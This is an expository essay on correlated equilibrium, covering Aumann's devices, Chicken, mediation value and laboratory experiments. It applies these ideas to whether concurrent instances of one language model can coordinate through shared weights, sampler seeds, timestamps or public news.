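# Correlated equilibrium and the signals that copies of an AI model share

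## How a shared signal creates a correlated equilibrium

In game theory, players in a correlated equilibrium cannot talk to one another but coordinate by each acting on a signal from outside the game, and none would do better by ignoring it. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. The scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Aumann shared with Thomas Schelling, gives the weather and a news event as examples of such signals.

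The idea is now relevant to AI systems because a company can run many copies of one language model at the same time. Each copy, called an *instance*, has its own text to read and cannot see what the others are doing. The instances still share a lot, including the numbers that make up the model and the date at the top of the text they read. Some of what they share might work as a signal, and some might play a different role. Telling the two apart requires a precise account of what a signal does in a game, which the example of a road crossing can provide.

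### Two drivers and a light

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can stop or go. Roth (2017) assigns payoffs to these choices in the lecture notes *Correlated Equilibria*. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and a driver who stops gets 0. If both go, they crash and get −100 each.

That is a complete *game*, with players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* for every player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. Players who are unsure what will happen compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A player may pick one action or use a *mixed strategy*, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In a *Nash equilibrium*, if players randomize, they do so independently, and no player gains by changing strategy alone.

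The crossing has three Nash equilibria, all of them poor. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops, so the one who stops never gets anything. In the third, both drivers randomize. A driver will randomize only if stopping and going have the same expected payoff, and stopping always gives 0. If the other driver stops with probability $p$, the expected payoff from going is $p - 100(1-p)$, which equals 0 when $p = 100/101$. Both drivers then stop in about 98% of meetings and crash in about one in 10,000, and each has an average payoff of 0.

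A traffic light does much better. Half the time it shows green to the first driver and red to the second, and half the time the reverse. Nobody crashes, and each driver's average payoff is 1/2. The drivers obey the light without police because neither can gain by disobeying it while the other obeys. A driver who sees red knows the other sees green, so going would cause a crash and lose 100. A driver who sees green knows the other will stop, so stopping would give up a payoff of 1.

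Drivers who randomize independently cannot reproduce this. If each driver tosses a private coin and goes on heads, both go in a quarter of all meetings. Lowering each driver's chance of going makes that outcome rarer, but the chance that both go is the product of the two separate chances, so it stays above zero whenever each driver sometimes goes.

### Aumann's device

A *correlation device* generalizes the light. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *Mixed, Correlated, and Evolutionary Equilibrium*, a chapter of their textbook, build it from a list of possible states, each with a probability that all the players agree on. Each player's information sorts the states into groups. When a state occurs, each player learns which group contains it, but may not learn the exact state. Each player also has a rule that assigns an action to every group. The resulting joint distribution of actions is a *correlated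 equilibrium* if no player could gain by switching to another rule based on the same information while the others keep to theirs.

At the crossing there are two states, and both drivers learn which one occurred. Aumann's 1974 paper uses a more complex device, which draws A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. The first player learns only whether A came up, and the second only whether C did. When B comes up, the first player knows "not A", the second knows "not C", and neither can tell what the other has learned. Forges and Ray recount this example in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (2024), a review with the same title as Aumann's paper.

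Any device in equilibrium can be converted to a standard form, in which a mediator stands between the device and the players. The mediator observes the state, works out which action each player's rule prescribes, and privately tells each player only that action. If the players obey, every combination of actions comes up exactly as often as before. No player gains by disobeying. A player who hears "stop" may know less than the original device revealed, since several different pieces of information could have led to stopping. But stopping was the best choice given each of those pieces, so it is still the best choice for a player who knows only that one of them holds.

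The standard form makes it possible to write the equilibrium as a list of inequalities. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the mediator picks the combination of actions $a$. Let $a_i$ be player $i$'s own part of that combination, $a_{-i}$ everyone else's part, and $u_i$ the player's payoff. The *obedience condition* requires, for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative action $b_i$, that

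$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

The left side sums the player's payoffs from obeying over all the recommendations the others may have heard, and the right side does the same for switching to $b_i$ while the others obey. Dividing both sides by the total probability of hearing $a_i$ turns them into expected payoffs given that recommendation.

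The obedience condition applies to a player who has already heard the advice, which makes it stricter than it may look. Roth gives a game with three actions in which two players get 1 each if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 1.1 each if both choose the third. A device that picks one of these three outcomes with equal probability gives each player 0.3 on average, while no fixed action gives a player more than 0 if the other follows the device. Players who had to decide in advance would therefore agree to follow it. But a player told to choose the third action is certain to lose 1.1 by obeying, and would get 0 by choosing another action. The device therefore fails the obedience condition and meets only a weaker standard, coarse correlated equilibrium, which suits players who can commit before they hear the advice.

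Because the inequalities are linear in the probabilities, the correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set with flat sides, which a computer can search by linear programming. A game's Nash equilibria need not form such a set. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's own recommendation gives no information about the others' recommendations.

The standard form has drawbacks. Osborne and Rubinstein warn that a device whose states are simply the outcomes of the game may have no natural interpretation. Forges and Ray cite work by Bach and Perea showing that the mediator's version gives the same outcomes but can leave the players with different beliefs when they act. In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, a vast majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations when an experimenter invites them to, though it is hard to establish why.

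### Chicken

At the crossing, the light's main service is to prevent a crash and share out the right of way. In the game of Chicken, a device can also raise the players' combined payoff above what any Nash equilibrium gives. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each can yield or dare. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

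| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in each of which one driver dares and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. It also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver yields with probability $q$, yielding gives an expected payoff of $6q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 4q$, and daring gives $7q$. The two are equal at $q = 2/3$, where each gives 14/3, or about 4.67. Each driver then dares a third of the time, so they crash in one meeting out of nine on average.

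Now suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, (yield, yield), (yield, dare) and (dare, yield), each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own move. There are two recommendations to check, yield and dare.

A driver told to yield knows that the other driver is equally likely to have been told to yield or to dare. If the other driver obeys, yielding has an expected payoff of $(6 + 2)/2 = 4$ and daring has an expected payoff of $(7 + 0)/2 = 3.5$, so the driver yields.

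A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield". Obeying pays 7 and yielding pays 6, so the driver dares.

The game is symmetric, so the same sums hold for the other driver, and the device is a correlated equilibrium. It pays each driver $(6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5$. No lottery over the Nash equilibria could do this: their combined payoffs are 9, 9 and about 9.33, against 10 here. Aumann's device with A, B and C produces just this pattern if the first player dares on A, the second dares on C, and both otherwise yield. (His 1974 game gave each player a third action, which the equilibrium never uses.)

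If the device always recommended (yield, yield), each driver would get 6 by obeying, but a driver sure that the other will yield would dare and get 7. A driver told to yield will obey only if the other is likely enough to dare. Suppose the device recommends (yield, yield) with probability $w$ and splits the remaining probability evenly between the two outcomes in which one driver dares. A driver told to yield then obeys as long as $6w + (1-w) \ge 7w$, which means $w \le 1/2$. Each driver's average payoff is $4.5 + 1.5w$, so the best device of this kind sets $w$ at 1/2 and gives each driver an average of 5.25. The signals must also be private, each seen by one driver only, because a driver who saw the whole draw would sometimes know that daring was safe.

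The Nobel Prize committee's background paper applies the same construction to two countries deciding whether to mobilize for war. A mediator sometimes advises both countries to hold back and sometimes advises only one. A country that isn't advised to hold back knows that its rival was, so it mobilizes. If the probabilities are set suitably, the two countries avoid war completely.

### Correlated equilibrium without a mediator

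Aumann's two papers on correlated equilibrium, published thirteen years apart, had different aims. According to Forges and Ray, the first was mainly meant to study players who base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Signals with agreed probabilities, such as traffic lights, were a special case. Rosenthal coined the phrase "correlated equilibrium" in the same year as that first paper.

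A shared signal can give odd results when players disagree about how likely its outcomes are. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine two people who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 from the favourite concert, 1 from the other, and nothing from going alone. The Bach lover is certain that one team will win tonight's match, and the Stravinsky lover is certain that the other team will. If they choose Bach when the first team wins and Stravinsky when the second does, both expect to get 2, though one of them is wrong.

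In 1987 Aumann ruled this out by assuming a *common prior*, meaning that before learning anything, all players assign the same probabilities to the possible states of the world. He also assumed that each player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given their information, and that this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). He proved that under these assumptions the players' actions must form a correlated equilibrium, and that every correlated equilibrium can arise this way.

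The proof takes fewer than a dozen lines. Its one trick is to define a state of the world as a description of everything that anyone might be unsure of, including what each player does. Each player knows part of this description, including their own action, and a rational player's action is best given what they know. Averaging over all the information that could lead a player to the same action gives the obedience condition. The state of the world takes the place of the device, so the theorem needs no traffic light or mediator.

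On this reading the players need not randomize. Each picks a definite action for definite reasons, and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about that action. Aumann's illustration has three players, two of whom went to the same business school. The third doesn't know what the school teaches but thinks its graduates will probably act alike. In his numerical version, the two graduates either both take one action or both take another, with equal probability. The third player has a safe choice that yields 2 in either case, and two gambles that yield 3 if the guess about the graduates is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the third player doesn't know which action the graduates will take, each gamble has an expected payoff of 1.5. The third player therefore makes the safe choice, and all three get 2. No player gets more than 1 in any mixed Nash equilibrium of that game. The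 two graduates have not colluded and may be acting separately.

The theorem depends heavily on the common prior, an assumption that Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls controversial. Aumann defended it by arguing that people may reasonably hold different probabilities if their information differs, but not if they have always had exactly the same information. A form of the theorem holds without the assumption, but it rules out very little. Aumann constructs a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet both players expect to win 3. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, supported Aumann's position but started from the "no arbitrage" principle that a group's bets should not give an outsider a sure profit.

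The theorem does not determine which correlated equilibrium the players reach, even when they have a common prior. For example, the mixed Nash equilibrium in Chicken satisfies every condition, though the players crash one time in nine. Rational players with the same prior may coordinate well or hardly at all, depending on what each of them knows.

### How an instance of a language model acts

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights*, the numbers that determine what the function computes, come from training and stay fixed while the model runs. An instance applies the function to its *context*, which is all the text it can read when it acts: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, any web search results, and whatever the instance has written so far. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* gives a default context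 limit of 1 million tokens for those two models. A token is a word or a piece of one.

From the context the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, then

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*. Suppose that at $T = 1$ there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 94% and 6%, and at $T = 2$ about 67% and 33%. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. A separate piece of software, the *sampler*, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats. An action such as "yield" therefore comes at the end of a chain of draws, which is often long because current models usually write out some reasoning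 before they answer.

Computers normally produce such draws by a fixed procedure that starts from a number, the *sampler seed*. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws. The model does not normally see this number. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide warns that outputs may differ between requests by default, and describes a seed setting that makes them more repeatable. If the seed, the other settings and the server configuration all match, OpenAI expects outputs to be mostly identical, with a small chance of a difference. Microsoft offers the same setting and also promises only a best effort.

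Anthropic controls the sampling settings for some Claude models, and developers can't change them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic dropped support for temperature and similar settings with Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request that changes the temperature from its default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a similar tool.

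Five things might play the traffic light's role for instances of one model that run at the same time and cannot communicate. The instances have identical weights. Their samplers may start from the same random seed. Their contexts may show the same timestamp, or identifiers that follow a common pattern. They may all read news of the same public event, such as an election result or the day's closing share prices. They also learned facts, habits of speech and obvious answers from the same training data.

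## What a signal seen by everyone can and cannot do

The traffic light at the crossing is a *public signal* because both drivers see it and each knows that the other sees it. Aumann's device with A, B and C sends *private signals*, because neither driver can always tell what the other has heard. A developer who copies one random number into the context of every instance creates a *shared draw*, which works like the traffic light. When the players' interests differ, a public signal can achieve less than a private one.

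### Why a public signal only mixes Nash equilibria

Suppose all the players have seen that the signal's value is $s$. Each then chooses an action, perhaps at random, and any randomizing happens separately. Nobody knows anything relevant that the others don't, so the players are back in the original game with nothing hidden. If none of them can gain by deviating, their strategies after $s$ must be a Nash equilibrium of that game. The same holds for every other value of the signal. Let $\sigma_i(a_i \mid s)$ be the probability that player $i$ takes action $a_i$ after seeing $s$. The joint distribution of actions is then

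$$p(a) = \sum_s P(s) \prod_i \sigma_i(a_i \mid s),$$

where the strategies for each $s$ form a Nash equilibrium. The signal picks the equilibrium, and its probabilities set the weights of the mixture. Any mixture is possible if the players have a *convention*, a shared rule that says which action goes with which signal.

Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, describes it as well known that even players who talk openly before a game and understand each other perfectly can reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria.

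In Aumann's version of Chicken, where drivers who both yield get 6 each, the three Nash equilibria have payoffs of (7, 2), (2, 7) and (14/3, 14/3). A public coin that decides which driver yields gives each an expected payoff of $(7 + 2)/2 = 4.5$. A public signal can only mix the three equilibria, so it cannot raise the expected combined payoff above the highest total among them, which is 28/3, or about 9.33.

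The coin does worse here than the mixed equilibrium, even though the mixed equilibrium sometimes leads to crashes. Drivers who randomize independently both yield in 4/9 of their meetings, and their combined payoff when they do is 12. Drivers who follow the coin never both yield. At the road crossing, where a crash means a loss of 100, the coin does better than the mixed equilibrium.

### What a private signal adds

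A mediator who speaks to each driver separately can do better. Let $p_{YY}$, $p_{YD}$, $p_{DY}$ and $p_{DD}$ be the probabilities of the four possible recommendations, with the row driver's action first. The row driver obeys "yield" if $6p_{YY} + 2p_{YD} \ge 7p_{YY}$, which simplifies to $2p_{YD} \ge p_{YY}$. For the column driver the condition is $2p_{DY} \ge p_{YY}$. Adding the two gives $p_{YD} + p_{DY} \ge p_{YY}$, and since all four probabilities sum to 1, $p_{YY}$ is at most 1/2. The drivers' combined payoff is

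$$12p_{YY} + 9(p_{YD} + p_{DY}) \;\le\; 9 + 3p_{YY} \;\le\; 10.5.$$

The best symmetric device, which half the time tells both drivers to yield, gives each an average payoff of 5.25. This reaches the limit, so no asymmetric device can give a higher total. Forges and Ray give a general formula for Chicken that leads to the same probabilities. A driver told to yield is only just willing to obey, since either action has an expected payoff of 14/3.

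Private signals can also do more harm than public ones. Suppose a device recommends a crash one time in five, and each outcome in which only one driver dares two times in five. A driver told to dare expects 14/3 from either action, and a driver told to yield knows that the other will dare, so neither gains by disobeying. Yet each gets only 3.6 on average. In *The Price of Mediation*, Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues (2014) showed that when payoffs are never negative and two players have two actions each, the worst correlated equilibrium gives at least 2/3 of the total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. In Chicken the ratio is 7.2/9, or 80%. In larger games it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

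### Why a shared draw and known roles are not enough

Two instances playing Chicken might try to build the best device from a shared draw. Suppose both contexts contain the same random number from 1 to 4. Each context also contains a *role*, information that differs between instances and tells each which part to play. Here, one instance reads that it is the row player and the other that it is the column player. By convention, both yield on 1 or 2, only the row player dares on 3, and only the column player dares on 4.

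If both follow the convention, every outcome has the same frequency as under the mediator. But an instance that reads a 1 can work out the other's recommendation as well as its own. It knows that the other is about to yield, so it can get 7 instead of 6 by daring. The convention is stable only on 3 and 4, where it selects a Nash equilibrium.

Letting each instance also toss its own coin doesn't help, because the coins are independent of one another and the formula for public signals still applies. A useful private signal must be correlated with what the other instances see, but leave its recipient unsure what that is.

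A public event can become such a signal if players sometimes miss it. In Blume's main example, a physician and a lawyer play a version of Chicken after exchanging messages that both can hear. Each understands the other's jargon with probability 2/3, and whoever doesn't understand yields. Their messages work as a coin toss that neither can bias, but each is unsure whether the other could read the result. Each gets 11/3 (about 3.67) on average, compared with 3.5 from the best public coin.

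The same arithmetic works in Aumann's version of Chicken without any conversation. Suppose a public coin decides which driver dares, each driver independently sees it with probability 2/3, and a driver who misses it yields. The three outcomes without a crash then have probability 1/3 each, neither driver gains by deviating, and each gets 5 on average. Instances that search for the same news and sometimes fail to find it might be in this position, if they know the odds of finding it and have roles.

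### Replacing the mediator by communication

Players who can send messages have more reliable methods. In *Correlated Equilibria and Communication in Games*, Forges distinguishes results by the communication they allow, from plain conversation to messages through noisy channels. According to Blume's review, Bárány showed that four or more players can reproduce every correlated equilibrium by talking privately in smaller groups. Two players have no third party to talk to, so they need an extra tool or assumption. Ben-Porath lets them exchange urns as well as messages. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin assume the players have limited computing power, which makes a cryptographic solution possible.

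Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, keep a mediator but allow it only one public announcement. Their worked example happens to produce the best device for Chicken. Each player picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and secretly sends it to a machine. The machine then announces one letter to both players, according to this table:

| | Column sends 1 | Column sends 2 | Column sends 3 | Column sends 4 |
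|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row sends 1** | a | a | a | b |
| **Row sends 2** | a | a | b | a |
| **Row sends 3** | a | b | b | b |
| **Row sends 4** | b | a | b | b |

A player who sent 1 or 2 yields on "a" and dares on "b". A player who sent 3 or 4 does the opposite. Of the 16 possible pairs of numbers, there are 8 where both players yield, 4 where only the row player dares, and 4 where only the column player dares.

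Suppose the row player sent 1 and hears "a". The column player must have sent 1, 2 or 3, and will yield in two of those three cases. The row player would hold the same belief if a private mediator had told it to yield, so it has the same reason to obey. Lehrer and Sorin prove that a table of this kind exists for any number of players and any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers.

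The letter is public, but a player needs a secret number to interpret it. This works only because the machine computes the letter from both numbers. Instances that cannot send anything can't use a date or a shared draw this way, because neither is related to the numbers they pick in secret.

### How much a mediator is worth

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, measure the benefit with two ratios, for games whose payoffs are never negative. The *mediation value* is the highest combined payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in any Nash equilibrium. The *enforcement value* is the highest combined payoff of any outcome divided by the highest in any correlated equilibrium. It measures what someone who could dictate every action would add to a mediator who can only advise. For Chicken they are

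$$\frac{10.5}{28/3} = \frac{9}{8} = 1.125 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12}{10.5} = \frac{8}{7} \approx 1.14.$$

A public signal has no effect on the mediation value in any game, because it can only produce a mixture of Nash equilibria, and a mixture cannot have a higher total payoff than the best equilibrium in it. But the mediation value is measured against the best Nash equilibrium, as if the players would reach it without a signal. If they might reach a bad one instead, a public signal could still help by steering them to a better one.

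With two players and two actions each, the mediation value never exceeds 4/3. Ashlagi and colleagues approach that limit with a family of games shaped like Chicken. If both players yield, they get $x-1$ each. If only one dares, that player gets $x$ and the other gets 1. If both dare, they crash and get nothing. A device that picks each of the three crash-free outcomes equally often gives an average total of $4x/3$, while the best Nash equilibrium gives $x+1$. The ratio of these totals is 10/9 at $x = 5$ and about 1.32 at $x = 100$.

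In slightly larger games the gain has no limit. In one example with three players and two actions each, everyone gets zero in every Nash equilibrium, but a correlated equilibrium gives them a total of 4.25. The second and third players act on a coin toss that the first player cannot see, while the first player chooses at random. If the first player could see the coin, they would always choose the action that paid them more, and one of the other two would then gain by breaking the agreement. A signal that all three can see would not help, because it can only select among Nash equilibria, which all give everyone zero.

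A private device can produce unlimited gains even with only two players, if one of them has a third action. Ashlagi and colleagues build a series of such games around one outcome with an enormous payoff. Players who randomize independently reach that outcome so rarely that it adds almost nothing to their total payoff, but the device can recommend it often enough for the total to grow without limit across the series.

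The enforcement value can be arbitrarily large even with two players and two actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 100 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 101 while the other gets nothing. No signal can make a player obey "cooperate", so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. The enforcement value is therefore 200/2, or 100.

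Ashlagi and colleagues also study a situation that many instances could face, in which each player picks a facility, such as a server, and the payoff depends on how many others pick the same one. With two players, a mediator cannot improve on the best Nash equilibrium if crowding never helps. With three players and two facilities, the gain can be unbounded. If there are two facilities and each one's payoff falls linearly with the number of players who pick it, the mediation value is at most about 1.62 for any number of players.

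### Instances with one goal

Copies of a model may all want the same thing, for example when one user sets them to work on one task. Let $v(s)$ be the expected payoff they share if they follow their convention after a shared draw of $s$. Before the draw, they expect

$$\sum_s P(s)\,v(s) \;\le\; \max_s v(s).$$

In a one-shot game, a shared draw cannot raise the instances' expected payoff above that of the best fixed plan. Their expected payoff is an average over the possible values of the draw, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. If $s^*$ is the value with the highest expected payoff, the instances could ignore the actual draw, always act as though it were $s^*$, and do at least as well. This limit also holds if the instances have no roles and must all follow the same rule, since they can all follow the rule for $s^*$.

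A private mediator would not help either, because the average payoff over the mediator's recommendations cannot exceed the payoff from the best combination of actions. That combination is already a Nash equilibrium, since no player can improve on the outcome that is best for everyone. If payoffs are never negative, the mediation and enforcement values are both 1.

The proof assumes that the draw carries no information about the payoffs. It therefore doesn't cover a weather forecast, which could help a team decide where to hold a picnic by telling them about the weather. The proof also compares the draw with the best fixed plan, which the instances may struggle to find. For example, ten copies that have to meet in one of ten identical rooms need a way to choose the same one. If a 7 appears in all their contexts, they may all choose room 7, although always using room 1 would work just as well.

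### Where a shared draw does help

A shared signal can make outcomes fairer between rivals. Suppose two instances work for different users who both want the last seat on a flight, and neither user gets it if both instances try to book. Two fixed plans work, but each always favours the same user. If the instances know their roles, they can use a shared coin to decide which one books, giving each user an even chance. The total benefit is the same as under a fixed plan, but neither user has to accept always losing.

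A team that needs to be unpredictable can be worse off using a shared signal if its opponent sees it too. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) describes a game, tested by Moreno and Wooders, in which three players each choose heads or tails. Two of them form a team that wins if all three choices match, and the third wins otherwise. If the team members toss separate coins, they win a quarter of the time, and no other way of randomizing independently guarantees them more. If they share a coin that the opponent can't see, they win half the time. An opponent who sees the coin and knows how the team uses it can beat them every time.

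The proof for a common goal fails here because the opponent responds to the whole pattern of play. Any fixed plan, including the one for $s^*$, would lose once the opponent expected it. In Moreno and Wooders's experiment, subjects could send each other private messages before playing, and the team members' choices were highly correlated.

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied the general case in 1997. Their *team-maxmin* problem is to find the highest payoff that a team can guarantee against an opponent when its members must randomize independently. If payoffs are never negative, a team of $k$ members with $m$ actions each can guarantee at least $1/m^{k-1}$ of what its best correlated plan guarantees. To do so, one member chooses actions with the same frequencies as in that plan, and the others choose uniformly at random. Every combination of actions then comes up with at least $1/m^{k-1}$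 of its probability under the plan.

A team can do much worse without a shared random draw that its opponent can't see. Suppose the team wins only if all its members pick the same option as the opponent. With three members and ten options, the team can guarantee a one in ten chance of winning if it has such a draw, but at most a one in a thousand chance if it doesn't.

**Agents with limited memory.** Suppose two instances act repeatedly, cannot remember earlier steps and do not know which step they are on. At first they succeed only if both choose A. After each success the winning choice switches between A and B, and after a failure it stays the same. If both always choose A, they succeed once and never again. If they toss separate coins at each step, they succeed a quarter of the time, and no other way of randomizing independently does better in the long run. If they both follow one shared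 coin, tossed again at each step, they succeed half the time.

The earlier proof covers only one-shot games. Here the instances must use the same rule at every step, while the best action keeps changing. A single random draw at the start would not help them. Memory would be better than any coin flip, because they could alternate between A and B and score every time. A step number in both instances' contexts would also let them do this.

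### Whether people follow recommendations

Economists have tested private recommendations in the laboratory, mostly with versions of Chicken. In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) used payoffs of 39 each if both players yielded, 3 each if both dared, and 48 for the one who dared and 9 for the other if only one did. The recommendations were for both to yield 25% of the time, for only the first player to dare 37.5% of the time, and for only the second to dare the other 37.5%. Players who always followed them would average 31.125 each, compared with 28.5 if a public coin toss decided who dared. Duffy and Feltovich report that subjects in the basic version followed the recommendations roughly 80% of the time and earned less than the theory predicted.

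People might follow a device's recommendations because doing so is an equilibrium, because they expect to earn more money, or because they want to please the experimenter. Duffy and Feltovich tried to separate these motives. They had 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, play Chicken for 40 rounds against changing opponents. Each player got 7 if both yielded and 0 if both dared. If only one dared, that player got 9 and the other got 3. In half the rounds, subjects received private recommendations from a device whose probabilities they knew. Duffy and Feltovich stressed in the instructions that following the recommendations was optional.

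Each subject received recommendations from one of four devices. The "good" device picked the three outcomes without a crash equally often. The "Nash" device was in effect a public coin, since each player could infer the other's recommendation from their own. The "bad" device recommended a crash one time in five and never recommended that both players yield. The "very good" device recommended that both yield 80% of the time, which was too often for a correlated equilibrium.

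| Device | Correlated equilibrium? | Average payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Matches expected from mixed Nash play | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Nash | Yes | 6.00 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Bad | Yes | 4.80 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
| Very good | No | 6.80 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

Some choices would match a recommendation by chance even if subjects ignored it, so the follow rates mean little without the next column. The good and Nash devices clearly influenced subjects. The very good device would have paid the most if followed, but it had almost no effect overall, which suggests that subjects noticed when obeying was a mistake. The bad device had only a weak effect, even though it was an equilibrium.

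Subjects earned 5.44 with the private device and 5.65 with the coin, although in theory the private device has the higher payoff. With no recommendations they earned 5.39. The differences in earnings between the four devices were not statistically significant, but with only four sessions per device, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) compared public and private devices more directly in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*. They chose payoffs that give obedient players 14 on average with either a public coin or a private device. For each device, 48 subjects played 20 rounds with random rematching. Subjects followed 78% of the coin's recommendations and 72% of the private device's, but the difference was not significant. The gap was clearer for advice to yield, which subjects followed 88% of the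 time with the coin and 75% with the private device. With the coin, a player told to yield knows that the other was told to dare, and would expect to lose 9 by disobeying. With the private device, the other player may also have been told to yield, so the expected loss is only 3.

How people respond to a signal also depends on its wording and on the payoffs. In a study by Duffy, Lai and Lim that Forges and Ray review, more subjects coordinated when public recommendations named an action than when they used a code. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal found that people followed recommendations less often when the two equilibria had more unequal payoffs.

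Cason and Sharma also investigated why people disobey recommendations. Subjects were more willing to follow their own recommendations when they played against computer programs that always followed theirs. The effect remained when the programs' earnings went to other human subjects, so concern for other people's payoffs could not explain it. Cason and Sharma concluded that people disobeyed because they were unsure what the other player expected and would do.

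## Identical weights: a shared decision rule, not a random signal

Identical weights act as a convention between two copies of a model, because they fix which action goes with which signal. Copies that read the same text will therefore often act alike, but their weights are not a correlation device in Aumann's sense. The distinction matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, where no signal can make players cooperate, though some philosophers and computer scientists argue that two copies should cooperate anyway.

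### Why constant weights carry no signal

A correlation device starts with an event that could have turned out differently. The light at the crossing is useful because it is sometimes red and sometimes green. Forges links correlated equilibrium to the opportunities players have when they consider the "extraneous environment" around their game. The players must also condition on the event, so at least some of them would have acted differently if the outcome had been different.

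Unlike a random signal, a model's weights are the same every time two of its instances meet. A device with only one possible state gives the players no information, so they play the original game with the beliefs they already had. If a plaque with a serial number replaced the traffic light, both drivers could read the number, but it would not help them take turns.

What the weights do fix is the response to everything that varies. Let $c_i$ be the context of instance $i$, and let $\pi_w(a_i \mid c_i)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ takes action $a_i$ after reading it. If the samplers draw independently, the joint distribution of actions is

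$$p(a) = \sum_c P(c) \prod_i \pi_w(a_i \mid c_i),$$

where $c$ lists the contexts of all the instances. This is the formula for public signals again, with contexts in place of the signal and one function $\pi_w$ in place of the players' separate strategies. Any correlation comes from $P(c)$. If the contexts never changed, the sum would have a single term and the actions would be statistically independent. Two instances that always answer "yield" agree every time, but neither answer carries any news about the other, because neither ever changes.

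Human drivers had to learn that red means stop. If a light turned purple, they would share a signal but have no rule for it. Instances with the same weights have a common rule for every context, including those that nobody foresaw. That rule may be bad, and could send two instances into the crossing at the same time when the light turns purple.

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus draw a similar distinction for social norms in *Dependency Equilibria*. They think it more adequate to say that norms govern people's mental set-ups directly than to explain norms as correlated equilibria, as other theorists had done. They find it odd to treat a norm as background information that people use to coordinate. Weights also govern an instance's behaviour directly. Human conventions tend to depend on people expecting one another to comply, whereas an instance follows its weights whether or not it knows that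 other instances exist.

### When the weights are unknown

A good objection is that whether something counts as random depends on what one knows, so someone who doesn't know how the weights will make the instances act can treat the weights as a random state. Aumann's 1987 theorem seems to support this, because his states of the world include everything that anyone is unsure of. He also allows "information" to cover experience, upbringing and genetic makeup, and weights are the closest thing an instance has to an upbringing. In his business-school example, the two graduates' actions are correlated only because the third player doesn't know what the school taught them.

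An instance may be just as ignorant of itself. It cannot read its own weights, and it may not know what it will choose until it has reasoned its way to an answer. Let $\mu(w)$ be the probability that an observer, or the instance itself, gives to each set of weights the model might have. From that point of view the joint distribution is

$$p(a) = \sum_w \mu(w) \sum_c P(c) \prod_i \pi_w(a_i \mid c_i),$$

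and now the weights do correlate the actions. Take two copies that must meet in one of ten rooms, and suppose their rule always picks the same room. An observer who thinks every room equally likely gives a probability of 1/10 to both copies choosing room 7. For two unrelated players the figure would be 1/100.

Game theorists have studied correlation without outside signals. Brandenburger and Friedenberg, in *Intrinsic correlation in games*, derive it from players' beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. Du (2012), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Higher Order Beliefs about Play*, proves that most correlated equilibria of any finite game can arise this way. Du also suggests that players may get their common prior from some earlier interaction. Copies of a model could get theirs from training.

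The objection is right about probability, but the weights are "drawn" only once, in training, which limits their use as a random signal. A shared coin could divide the last seats on flights fairly between two users, but weights that happen to favour the user whose name comes first in the alphabet will favour that user on every flight. The weights also work poorly as a team's secret draw, because an opponent who can run the same model can find out how it responds.

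The obedience condition still applies, and copies that want to meet satisfy it. An instance that finds itself choosing room 7 infers that the other will choose it too, so its best option is to go there.

That inference goes a step beyond Aumann's model, though. Aumann asked how a player's own choice could help the player guess what others will do. He answered that the player relies on the information that led to the choice, as a driver relies on the red light and not on the act of stopping. An instance cannot observe its weights the way a driver observes a light. If both contexts are identical and already known, it can learn about the weights only by seeing where its own reasoning leads, so its choice is itself the evidence.

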